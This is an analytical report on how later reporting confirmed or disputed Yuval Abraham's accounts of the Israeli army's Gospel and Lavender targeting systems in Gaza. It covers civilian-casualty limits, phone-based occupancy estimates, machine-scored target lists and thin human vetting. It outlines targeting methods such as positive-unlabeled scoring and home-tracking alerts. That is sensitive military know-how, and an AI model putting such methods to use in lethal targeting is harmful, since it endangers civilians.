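# How later reporting confirmed, extended or disputed Yuval Abraham's Gospel and Lavender stories

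## What Abraham reported and how the army first answered, November 2023 to September 2024

The Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) and Lavender are software systems that Israel's army, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), has used to help choose targets in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel combines intelligence data to recommend places to strike, mainly buildings and other structures. According to the account that first made Lavender public, it scores Gaza residents by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the territory, or of the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army calls Lavender a database. Both systems became widely known during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel of 7 October 2023, and most of what outsiders believe about their use comes from the reporting of Yuval Abraham.

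Yuval Abraham is a journalist and filmmaker in Jerusalem. He writes for +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and for its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. Both published his investigations of the Gospel on 30 November 2023 and of Lavender on 3 April 2024. Two American newspapers later tested much of his reporting with their own sources.

For *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's Gospel investigation, Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom were describing earlier wars. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had worked first-hand with AI that generates targets for assassination. Abraham identified some of the six by initials but named none of them.

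### The claims

1. The Gospel sharply raised the rate at which the army could produce new targets, among them the homes of suspected militants.
2. Lavender scored people in Gaza, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants.
3. Officers adopted its output with very little human check. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.
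4. The army knew that about 10 percent of the markings were errors.
5. The army struck marked people at home, usually at night with their families present. Tracking tools, one of them called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target came in.
6. The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative, meaning a low-ranking member of an armed wing, and more than 100 for a senior commander.
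7. Software estimated the number of civilians in a house crudely.
8. The army used unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save the expensive ones.
9. After strikes on junior operatives it seldom checked whom it had killed.

The army checked that targets were male because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings. A woman's voice on the phone meant that the software had probably made a mistake. The check could not catch a man wrongly identified as a militant. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said the most common error arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home.

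To estimate how many civilians were in a house, the software took the number of people who had lived there before the war, judging by the building's size and its list of residents, and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighborhood counted as a house with five. Nobody watched the house to check the figure, and displaced families were crowding into other people's homes. The limits on civilian deaths could restrain commanders only if the count was accurate. An officer with a limit of 15 and a false count of 12 would have seen no obstacle to a strike.

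The two investigations differ somewhat on whether officers knew how many people they would kill. In November one of Abraham's sources had said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", and five sources confirmed that the target file held a figure. In April a source told him that the model was "not connected to reality". Both can be true in the sense that a file can hold a precise number that is wrong.

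The April sources also differed about dates and numbers. One said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative, and another said 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, which made it hard to bomb a house with the whole family in it, and then rose again. An officer called A. remembered the permissive rule lasting for most of his service. E., a third officer, thought the mass bombing of junior militants had stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. But another source said the tracking lists grew to include "everyone" on Lavender's list a few weeks into the war, when ground troops had entered Gaza. So "15 to 20" is best read as a maximum that several people recalled differently. For the strike of 2 December 2023 on a senior commander, the head of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion, B. said the officers expected to kill over 100 civilians. Another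 source said the army authorized about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. For comparison, Abraham cited Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State, who had said in 2021 that the permitted number was typically zero for a low-level commander and was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

### What the army had already advertised

The army had made Abraham's first claim public four weeks before his first article. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson announced that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), a senior intelligence official credited the army's target bank, its store of people and places already researched as possible targets, with more than 11,000 strikes since 7 October. Defense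 Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* relayed an Israeli Air Force announcement that put the number of targets attacked at over 12,000. By 10 November the army had counted 15,000, or about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 140 a day in the eleven-day war of May 2021.

Strike counts are weak evidence of what the software contributed, because an army that widens its definition of a target will also strike more of them. The army itself classed half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days as "power targets", which +972 Magazine reported include residential towers, banks, universities and government offices. The supply of targets is better evidence. Officers from the wars of 2014 and 2021 told Abraham that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks. In late 2023, the air force had not run out of them after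 nearly two months of strikes at a much higher rate.

Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff until January 2023, had given two very different figures for the rise in the rate of new targets. In an interview with the Israeli news site Ynet, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023, he said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza at times, but produced 100 new ones a day in the 2021 war. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. In November 2022, however, he had said that with AI the Intelligence Directorate produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a 12-fold increase, as JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022) reported. The "machine" he described to Ynet was also not a single program but the Targets Administrative Division, a unit that the army set up in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI. Kochavi's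 figures therefore support a large rise, but they don't establish how large it was or how much of it was due to the Gospel.

### "Simply a database"

The army answered the Lavender investigation with a much flatter denial. In a response to the Guardian, which ran the story on the same day as +972, the IDF denied using any AI "that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that officers weighed expected civilian harm strike by strike, with no blanket figure. It also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that pilots dropped the unguided ones with the help of onboard systems that calculate the release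 point.

If true, this refutes the claims that the army had a fixed allowance for civilian deaths and that Lavender was a scoring system. On other points the army did not quite address what Abraham had written. He described what officers did, while the army described what its directives require, and an officer can break a directive or satisfy it in 20 seconds. The army rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which does not rule out a practice of striking people at home. It did not mention Where's Daddy? or the 10 percent error rate, and about checks after a strike it said only that "exceptional incidents" undergo examination. The two accounts hardly conflict on munitions. Abraham cited a December 2023 CNN report that American intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the bombs were unguided, which is compatible with most being guided. That estimate confirms,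 from a separate source, that the army used unguided bombs heavily, but the evidence that it reserved them for junior operatives came only from three of Abraham's officers.

Some of the army's public statements were also less categorical than its denial. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April army spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about alleged Hamas targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a comparison of the two accounts by international lawyers, noted that the army did not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

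The sharpest difficulty for the denial came from inside Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. On 11 April the Guardian reported on a recording of a talk that the unit's head of data science and AI, whom the Israeli press calls Colonel Yoav, had given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. It had been no secret at the time. The colonel explained the method in outline, in The Jerusalem Post's account: his team took a group it already knew, calculated the members' close circle of contacts, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. In the 2021 war this helped to produce 200 new targets in ten days, work that had at times taken almost a year. Ynetnews quoted him as saying that the tool could pick out "dangerous individuals" from a pool of people in seconds. (Kochavi's 100 a day would have made about 1,000 in the same ten days. Presumably he was counting buildings and launch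 sites as well as people.)

The army's statement that it uses no AI to identify operatives is hard to reconcile with the colonel's talk, and as worded it looks wrong, at least for 2021, the year the colonel was describing. The colonel described the tool as one "for finding new terrorists", in words that Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes, and a search that moves outward through a suspect's contacts will reach people whom nobody has yet identified. Two points favour the army. Its denial was in the present tense, so it may not have covered 2021. And according to Ynetnews, the system found the leaders of rocket units within "a large pool of known militants", which would make it a tool for sorting people whom analysts had already identified. The colonel also did not name Lavender, and a talk from February 2023 cannot show how officers treated the software's output after that October.

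### One set of witnesses

The Guardian's story of 3 April relied on the same sources as Abraham's, as The Conversation pointed out. Abraham's team had shared the sources' accounts with the paper, Fortune (2024) noted. A second newsroom had seen the testimony and chosen to publish it, which gives some protection against careless or invented reporting, but none against an officer who misremembered, exaggerated, or took the habits of his own operations room for those of the whole army. Independent corroboration has to come from people or documents that another outlet found for itself. By that standard, the Lavender claims rested on six officers in April 2024, however many outlets repeated them.

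The Guardian's earlier report on the Gospel, from December 2023, quoted a former senior military source of its own on how the army estimated the number of civilians left in a building. The source called this measurement very accurate, but Abraham's officers said otherwise in April 2024. The report cited the people who had spoken to +972 and Local Call for the Gospel's recommendations to strike private homes.

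### What outsiders could establish by September 2024

Human Rights Watch, an international monitoring group, made that year's most thorough attempt to find evidence beyond the testimony. In a September 2024 paper, its researchers drew on official statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and material that the army had put online, apparently by mistake.

They concluded that the colonel's tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and that it used positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, here militants and civilians. A positive-unlabeled classifier starts with confirmed examples of only one kind, the people the army already suspects, and a much larger group of unlabeled people. It looks for traits the suspects share and scores everyone else by them. Some of these traits may be ordinary. In a 2021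 book on military AI, Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, suggested membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, or frequent changes of phone or address. People in a war often change phones and addresses. Because the unlabeled group contains no confirmed civilians, it is hard to tell how often the scores are wrong, which is some reason for caution about the 10 percent figure too. All this supports the claim that the army scored people but has no bearing on the figure of 37,000.

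The group went further on Where's Daddy?, confirming that the army was using a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a given place. It could not verify any other technical details.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found data that the army may have used to estimate civilian numbers. The data, in the source code of the army's evacuation website, covered 620 blocks of Gaza, the same number as on a live map that army officers had shown reporters in October 2023. That map used mobile phone locations to color each block by the share of its residents who had left. One of the officers, Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha, conceded to the New York Times that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system". The website data included troop positions that matched mid-November 2023 and population figures consistent with a census ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not prove what the army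 used the file for. If the army did use it for the estimates, the population figures were out of date even before anyone subtracted the people who had fled. The claim about these estimates was the only one about civilian harm for which an outside group had found something like a document.

For the rest, Human Rights Watch wrote that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. A few months earlier, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, had stated that nobody could fully judge the reports without full access to the army's systems. That standard is perhaps too strict for some of the reports, since other officers would know how long an officer spent on a name and how many deaths his commander would accept.

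## How many civilians a strike could endanger: the New York Times investigation of December 2024

For an investigation published on 26 December 2024, seven New York Times reporters read dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters verified the orders they described with officers who knew the contents. *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency story in The Forward, said the investigation confirmed and deepened earlier reporting by +972 and other Israeli outlets.

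The Times, like Abraham, kept most of its sources anonymous, so outsiders can't rule out that some of his six officers were among them. Even if all six were, the Times also had records and about 20 other sources with direct experience of targeting. It also gave dates and numbers for the orders, details on which Abraham's sources had disagreed. The Times briefly covered the army's use of AI to find new targets, but most of what it added was about how many civilians an officer could put at risk.

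### The orders of 7 and 8 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the army's leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. They could use it against thousands of minor military sites and junior fighters, including the lowest-ranking, that the army had not focused on in earlier campaigns. The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters account, reports that the army could now attack these fighters at home among relatives and neighbors, instead of only when they were alone outside. If the target was near a school or a clinic, the officer needed a senior commander's approval. Senior commanders regularly gave it, according to Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*.

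The army has four levels of risk to civilians for a strike: none, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers generally had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, they could sometimes risk five deaths and, on rare occasions, 10. The order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

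This confirms the higher of the two figures that Abraham's sources gave for a junior operative, 15 and 20, but changes what the figure means. Abraham's sources described the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in order to kill a man of that rank, while the Times described a limit on an officer's authority, which covered military sites as well as men. The difference may not have mattered much to a family living with a junior operative, but it matters for the army's statement of April 2024 that it had no blanket figure and weighed the expected harm strike by strike. Officers can weigh each strike and still have a general maximum of 20, so the second half of that statement may be true, but the first half is misleading at best.

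Abraham's lower figure has separate support. In the same week as the Times investigation, the Washington Post reported, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, that Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organization that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio had been one civilian for a high-level militant. That is stricter than the earlier practice the Times described, so the earlier standard is not quite settled. By either account, 20 civilians for a foot soldier is a very large increase.

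From November 2023 the army tightened its rules and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in attacks on low-level targets, presumably to 10. The rules remained far more permissive than before the war. None of the officers who spoke to Abraham mentioned a limit of 10. The Times investigation supports the account that the rules were very permissive at first and somewhat tighter later, but not B.'s memory that the limit dropped to five early on. B. may have been describing his own commander's practice, since an officer with the authority to risk 20 deaths can set a lower limit for his staff.

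The Times also found a rule that Abraham had not reported. On 8 October the leadership capped the number of civilians whom all strikes in Gaza together could endanger at 500 a day, and two days later it removed the cap. (Common Dreams describes the order itself as removing an earlier limit, which seems to conflate the two decisions.) The cap would have been a real constraint, because at the early pace of about 430 targets a day it allowed an average of little more than one endangered civilian per target. Twenty-five strikes at the highest risk level would have reached it. After the cap was removed, the army still had limits for single strikes but none for the daily total. It fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024).

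The two investigations nearly agree about senior commanders. The Times also found that on a few occasions senior officers approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 civilians. The army has since denied a documentary's claim of a much higher figure for a single strike, as Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports.

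Casualty records are consistent with looser rules, although they can't show how many civilian deaths commanders expected. Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any similar period anywhere in the world, according to the Times comparison quoted in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Strikes on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October killed at least 126 civilians, 68 of them children, and between 12 and 24 fighters. Strikes in al-Mawasi in July 2024 killed at least 55 civilians, so very deadly attacks continued after the army had halved its limit for low-level targets.

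The army also cut back on "roof knocks", the small warning shots that give residents time to leave before a larger strike. Its commanders disliked warnings, and the case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, suggests why. In 2014 he escaped an attempt on his life after warnings meant to protect civilians. In October 2023 the army struck without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

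### A limit is not a quota

In a 700-word statement to the Times, the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict "unprecedented" and argued that this affected the choice of military targets and the precautions that were feasible. It also noted that Hamas operates among civilians. The army thus conceded more than it had in answer to Abraham, though acknowledging that the rules changed does not confirm the figure of 20.

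*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, offers a fuller defense from outside the army. The retired American commanders who wrote it, whom the army had briefed on a visit to Israel, accept that the army raised its limits but object to what the Times inferred from them. A casualty limit, they argue, determines who may approve a strike, and the decision goes to someone more senior if the expected harm exceeds it. Even within the limit, the officer must judge whether the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is the legal rule of proportionality, and must take all feasible precautions. On this view, whether a strike falls within the limit does not determine whether it is lawful. The commanders also complain that the Times described deadly strikes but not the ones that were called off.

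They are right about how such limits work, and the limit of 20 does not show how many people a typical strike killed. If 20 people had died at each of the 15,000 targets struck by 10 November, the toll would have been 300,000. The estimated toll for the first two months was a little over 15,000, including fighters.

But their argument also counts against the army. If a limit is meant to send riskier decisions to more experienced people, raising it to 20 removed that protection from many of the strikes that used to need it most. The commanders explain high civilian losses by the military value of killing a Hamas commander, but the order also covered the lowest-ranking fighters, whose deaths brought the least advantage. Officers surely varied in how carefully they weighed civilian losses against military advantage. The Times reported that some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, but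 that five senior officers described the mood in the army with the same phrase, *harbu darbu*, Hebrew slang for attacking an enemy without restraint. Even a careful officer needed to know how many civilians were in the building.

### Counting people by their phones

In earlier campaigns the army had commonly kept a building under extensive surveillance before striking it. In this war it often relied on a statistical model instead. As the Times described it, the calculation had four steps:

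1. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors.
2. It compared phone use in each sector with the level before the war.
3. It treated the result as the share of residents who were still there.
4. It applied that share to the number of people who used to live in the building it meant to strike.

In short, the estimate was the building's prewar population multiplied by current phone use and divided by prewar phone use.

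Abraham's sources had described this calculation, but not how the army estimated the share of people who had left. The Times established that the army used phone data. The number of sectors also matches the 620 blocks in the army data that Human Rights Watch had found online, which makes it more likely that the army used that file, or one like it, to estimate civilian harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method can fail. A sector had 4,000 phones in use before the war and has 1,000 now, so the model estimates that 25 percent of residents remain. A building that used to house 40 people gets an estimate of 10. Because that is under 20, a mid-ranking officer may approve the strike. But suppose half of the residents stayed, and half of their 2,000 phones have no power. The model still estimates 10 people in the building, although 20 are there. Suppose also that 30 relatives from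 nearby houses in the sector have moved in. The building now holds 50 people, but the estimate is still 10 because moving within a sector doesn't change its phone use.

In Gaza, Israel cut the power lines, the only power station stopped working under the fuel blockade, and the phone network suffered massive damage, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. Displaced families also crowded into other people's homes. The army could in principle have corrected for dead phones by raising its estimates wherever the power or the network was down, but it could not have used data on whole sectors to correct for crowding.

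The model could also have been accurate on average across a sector and still have undercounted the people in the houses that the army bombed. Families mostly flee together, so when three quarters of a neighborhood's residents leave, many houses are empty while others are full or overfull. Almost no house is left with 25 percent of its usual residents. If the army strikes a house because a wanted man has just come home, it is probably choosing one of the full ones.

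The Washington Post's account comes from a soldier whose unit had orders to use such software for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit's analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to get the number of people in a district, then divided it by the number estimated to live there. The system worked like a traffic light, showing green for a building with an occupancy of 25 percent or less. Analysts could then pass the building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The soldier said he was stunned by how simple the analysis was. It did not account for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children who had none. He said calling people to see if they were home would have taken far longer but would have been more accurate.

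The children missing from the phone data matter more in the Post's version than in the Times's. Dividing phones by residents, as the Post describes, doesn't allow for people without phones, whereas comparing phone use with earlier phone use, as the Times describes, does, provided that they leave together with people who have them. Before the war Gaza had 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions, by the official count that Human Rights Watch cites, and about 2.3 million people, which is roughly 45 subscriptions for every 100 residents. The analysts may have adjusted for this. If they didn't, a district that nobody had left would have shown an occupancy of 45 percent, and the light would have turned green with more than half of the residents still at home. A percentage also doesn't reflect a building's size. A quarter of a tower's 200 residents is 50 people, far above the limit of 20, and the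 commander would have had to notice that himself.

This is one soldier's account of one campaign. Two people told the Post that the army's estimates also drew on software that analyzed drone footage, which might have caught some of these errors. The army said that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". That may be true compared with bombing without any estimate, but it is doubtful compared with watching the building or telephoning the people inside.

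### Unguided bombs and uncounted deaths

The Times also confirmed that the army dropped unguided bombs, and reported that it did so because the air force was running low on the kits that convert them into guided ones. Abraham's sources had given what looks like a different reason, that junior operatives were not worth an expensive weapon. According to TRT World's account of the same testimony, the army would not strike a junior operative in a high-rise because that required a "floor bomb", which is more expensive and precise and does less damage to the surroundings.

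The two explanations are compatible, because an officer Abraham quoted, C., mentioned a shortage of the expensive bombs as well as their price. An air force short of these bombs has to ration them, and Abraham's officers described how it did so. The Times independently supports the shortage, but a shortage alone doesn't show that the air force rationed the bombs by the target's rank, since a crew without a guidance kit would drop an unguided bomb regardless of who the target was.

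Better guidance would not have removed the danger to families. The army was using 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs, which can collapse a house on everyone inside even when they land exactly on target.

Abraham's sources had said that after killing a junior operative, the army seldom checked whom it had hit. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely counted the civilians it had killed. The paper also found that the army often held no review of civilian harm after a strike and often failed to punish officers for wrongdoing. The Times's claim was about the number of dead rather than their identities, but an army that did not count the dead is unlikely to have identified them. The army's April 2024 statement that it examines "exceptional incidents" is compatible with both claims, since it does not cover ordinary strikes.

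Without those counts, the army had no good way to find out that its phone model was wrong, because testing such a model requires comparing the estimate for a building with the number of people who were actually in it. An officer who expected 10 deaths and caused 50 would have no reason to distrust the next estimate. The army would also have little evidence of its own that its tools had reduced civilian harm.

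## How the systems were used and checked: the Washington Post's "AI factory" investigation of December 2024

Three days after the Times investigation, the Washington Post published one about the software itself and the people who worked with it. Elizabeth Dwoskin's (2024) *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many spoke anonymously, including a soldier who could have been prosecuted, since it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without the government's approval.

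The article credits +972 with first reporting Lavender's existence and its scoring system. Dwoskin therefore knew Abraham's account when she questioned her own sources, some of whom may also have been his. A few shared sources would matter more among her dozen or so than among the 100 people the Times interviewed. She attributes her account of the human checks to individual people and does not cite the documents for it.

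### From "the pool" to the target bank

Unit 8200 and Israel's spy agency, the Mossad, built one database for all military intelligence after communications failed in Israel's 2006 war against the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. The army calls the database "the pool". To find targets, the army later collected billions of signals from drones, F-35 jets, underground seismic sensors and intercepted communications, and paired them with records of phone numbers, known contacts and chat groups.

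The Gospel lets soldiers search this store. According to the Post, it runs on hundreds of predictive algorithms, many of which do one narrow job. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. A recommendation reached the target bank in four steps:

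1. The algorithms search the data and make predictions.
2. The Gospel combines them and gives the coordinates of a tunnel, a rocket or another possible target.
3. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendation.
4. If it survives, a senior officer enters it in the target bank.

Software that speeds up the search for targets does not speed up their vetting. Traditionally, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had written in his book that AI would "blast open" this "human bottleneck". But if an army finds targets in minutes and takes hours to check them, a backlog soon builds up, and the army can clear it only by adding analysts or checking less.

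Both newspapers support Abraham's claim that the software greatly increased the supply of targets. Two people told the Post that the army used the Gospel to refill the target bank when it ran low. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force had gone through much of the old list within days, and five officers described encouragement to propose a certain number of new targets each day. The army's own account is similar. An explanation that the IDF (2024) updated in October 2026 describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research.

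Abraham wrote that the Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people, whereas the Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from the other algorithms. The Post's description is plausible, since a family home usually becomes a target because of someone who lives there. If it is correct, the system could recommend a house to an analyst because of a mistake about a man.

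### Is Lavender a database or a scoring program?

Three people told the Post that Lavender, which dates from 2020, lists possible Hamas and Islamic Jihad militants and scores each person's likelihood of membership as a percentage. A score could rise if the person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or was named in Hamas files.

Abraham had reported a rating from 1 to 100, but he took the chat groups and changes of phone from Sariel's book, which recommends such a program without naming Lavender. The Post's sources attributed these factors to Lavender, though they are so close to the book's examples that someone may have been recalling the book. The Hamas files are new, and seem much better evidence than a new phone number. The date of 2020 suggests that Abraham was wrong, or at least imprecise, to write that the army developed Lavender for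 the current war. The date also fits the talk by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described using such a tool in 2021.

Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Israel had long kept databases, including one code-named Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. The Times doesn't mention a score. At first sight, its account supports the army's description of Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence.

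But a database can store a score. Suppose a record holds a man's name, phone number, address and a score of 82. A data scientist who trained the model would call Lavender a scoring program. An infantry officer who looks the man up to get his phone number would call it a database, and both would be right. The Post uses both descriptions. The army's wording is also compatible with a score, because the IDF says Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives. If the army is more certain about some people in it than others, a percentage would be an obvious way to record that.

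Lavender is probably a database that includes scores, which makes the army's phrase "simply a database" misleading. It might instead hold only people whom analysts had identified by hand, while some other program did the scoring. An officer who relied on a listing would then have relied on a colleague's earlier judgment instead of a prediction. That would be less alarming but still not safe, since six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes contained outdated information. It would also mean that both Abraham's sources and Dwoskin's had attached the name to the wrong software.

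Whether a person's score made him a potential target depended on the threshold that officers set. A man with a score of 75 would not be a potential target at a threshold of 80, but he would become one if officers lowered it to 70, even if nothing about him had changed. B. told Abraham that officers lowered the threshold on days when they had run out of targets, and that the number of potential targets peaked at 37,000. Neither newspaper confirmed that figure, but the Times reported that most intelligence units were mainly trying to locate "tens of thousands" of low-ranking militants, which is the same order of magnitude.

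### What counted as a check

The practices that soldiers described range from a fairly demanding check to none at all.

| What officers needed before they treated a man as a target | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support Lavender's prediction (the rule until the war) | Two people, to the Post |
| One such piece (from the outset of the war) | The same two people |
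| A phone call in which he spoke of his involvement in Hamas's military wing | Some officers, to the Times |
| His listing in Lavender (in some units) | Three officers, to the Times |
| Confirmation that he was male (at certain times) | One person, to the Post; also Abraham's sources |
| Nothing beyond Lavender's prediction (in some cases, in the Gaza division) | One soldier, to the Post |

At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of verification varied by unit. Only six officers had spoken to Abraham about Lavender, so at least two of these eight were new witnesses. But the person who told the Post about the male-only check could conceivably have been B.

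Abraham wrote that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names. A source of the Post also remembered checks weakening as the war went on. He said the army at first cut the intelligence work in half, which he thought acceptable in a war, and "then they sometimes cut all the work." But practice varied between units, which counts against Abraham's picture of a single protocol that everybody followed.

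Abraham's most famous detail, the "20 seconds", came from B. alone, and neither newspaper found it independently. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because B. was timing only the step in which he listened to a voice to tell whether it was a man's. An examination of the expected civilian harm came afterwards. The 20 seconds is best treated as one officer's believable account of his own routine.

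The "rubber stamp" claim has held up better. An officer who treated a listing as enough, or checked only that the target was male, added almost nothing to the software's output, however long he took. Three officers in the Times and two people in the Post described such work. Their accounts confirm the practice but don't establish how many of the strikes it led to.

One of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to "incriminate every target". The Post's figure of about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the target factory allows a rough test of this claim. If all of them had vetted people for 12 hours a day, they could have spent five minutes on each of 37,000 people in less than a day, an hour on each in less than 11 days, or five hours on each in about seven weeks. The real times would have been longer, because not all of the soldiers were vetting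 and they had buildings to vet as well. Still, a shortage of staff much better explains why the army could not investigate everyone thoroughly than why checks lasted only seconds.

The army told the Times that officers always verified the output of automated systems. It denied that relying on a listing was policy, and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. An intelligence official likewise told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. But a signature is compatible with every row of the table, and a superior can only overrule an analyst for relying on Lavender if the superior knows about it. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not distinguish software's findings from those of human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one said. An analyst could click through to the underlying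 information, and presumably an immediate superior could too, but a senior commander who read only the report would not have known if the analyst had relied solely on software.

### Finding people at home

The Times described software that did much of the same work as Where's Daddy?, though neither newspaper mentioned that name. Israel controls Gaza's phone networks, and in one common method, software automatically compared a phone's location with its owner's home address and flagged and recorded the owner's calls when the two roughly matched. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to determine whether they had found a wanted militant. Once satisfied, officers planned an attack, such as a missile strike if he seemed to be staying the night at home.

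Human Rights Watch had already confirmed that the army used a tool with the function Abraham described. With the Times's account, there is good independent evidence that the army tracked people to their homes automatically and struck them there. Abraham was still the only source for the tool's name.

In Abraham's account, officers entered people whom Lavender had already marked, and the alert that a man was home led directly to the bombing of his house. In the Times's account, the match between phone and home led to more listening, which might have cleared the man. A soldier listening to the calls could notice that the phone had passed to a brother or a son, and so catch the mistake that B. called the most common. Some units may well have worked one way and some the other.

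The Post also reported a method that Abraham had not, in which the army used facial recognition to compare real-time photographs of people inside their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The soldier who described the photographs would not explain how the army obtained them. The matches seemed accurate. They could have revealed that someone else had a target's phone, but they couldn't show that the man in both pictures was still an active member of Hamas, and some soldiers worried that targets might not be. Some of the people in the photographs may have been relatives, and the soldier said that commanders accepted that they would die too. If he is right, the army sometimes attacked a house even when it had better evidence of who was inside than its phone-based estimate.

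An alert about a man's location is useful only while he stays there. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between when the risk to civilians was assessed and when the strike took place. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Abraham had also reported strikes on homes when the target was not there.

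The army could do far better when it took the time. Three officers described hacking a target's phone to listen to the conversations around him. Sometimes they could tell how many floors he had climbed. Early in the war, officers often had no time to do this for low-ranking militants.

### The dispute inside Unit 8200

Some doubts about the software arose in the army's senior ranks before the war. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found some Arabic-language systems inaccurate because they failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. The Post also reported, citing two people, that an audit of a language-processing tool had found it less accurate than a human officer. This may have been the same audit.

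The audit does not confirm the 10 percent error rate Abraham reported for Lavender. It tested how well software interpreted Arabic, whereas the army checked a sample of several hundred names to see whether the people Lavender had marked were affiliated with Hamas. The 10 percent figure applies only to the threshold at which the army drew the sample, and a lower threshold would normally produce more errors. The figure also depends on how the checkers defined Hamas affiliation. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defense workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some mistakes as correct identifications.

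Poor handling of Arabic could still have affected targeting. According to the Times, some units used speech-to-text software to translate the calls they used to confirm that a man was a militant. It is unknown whether the audit had covered this software.

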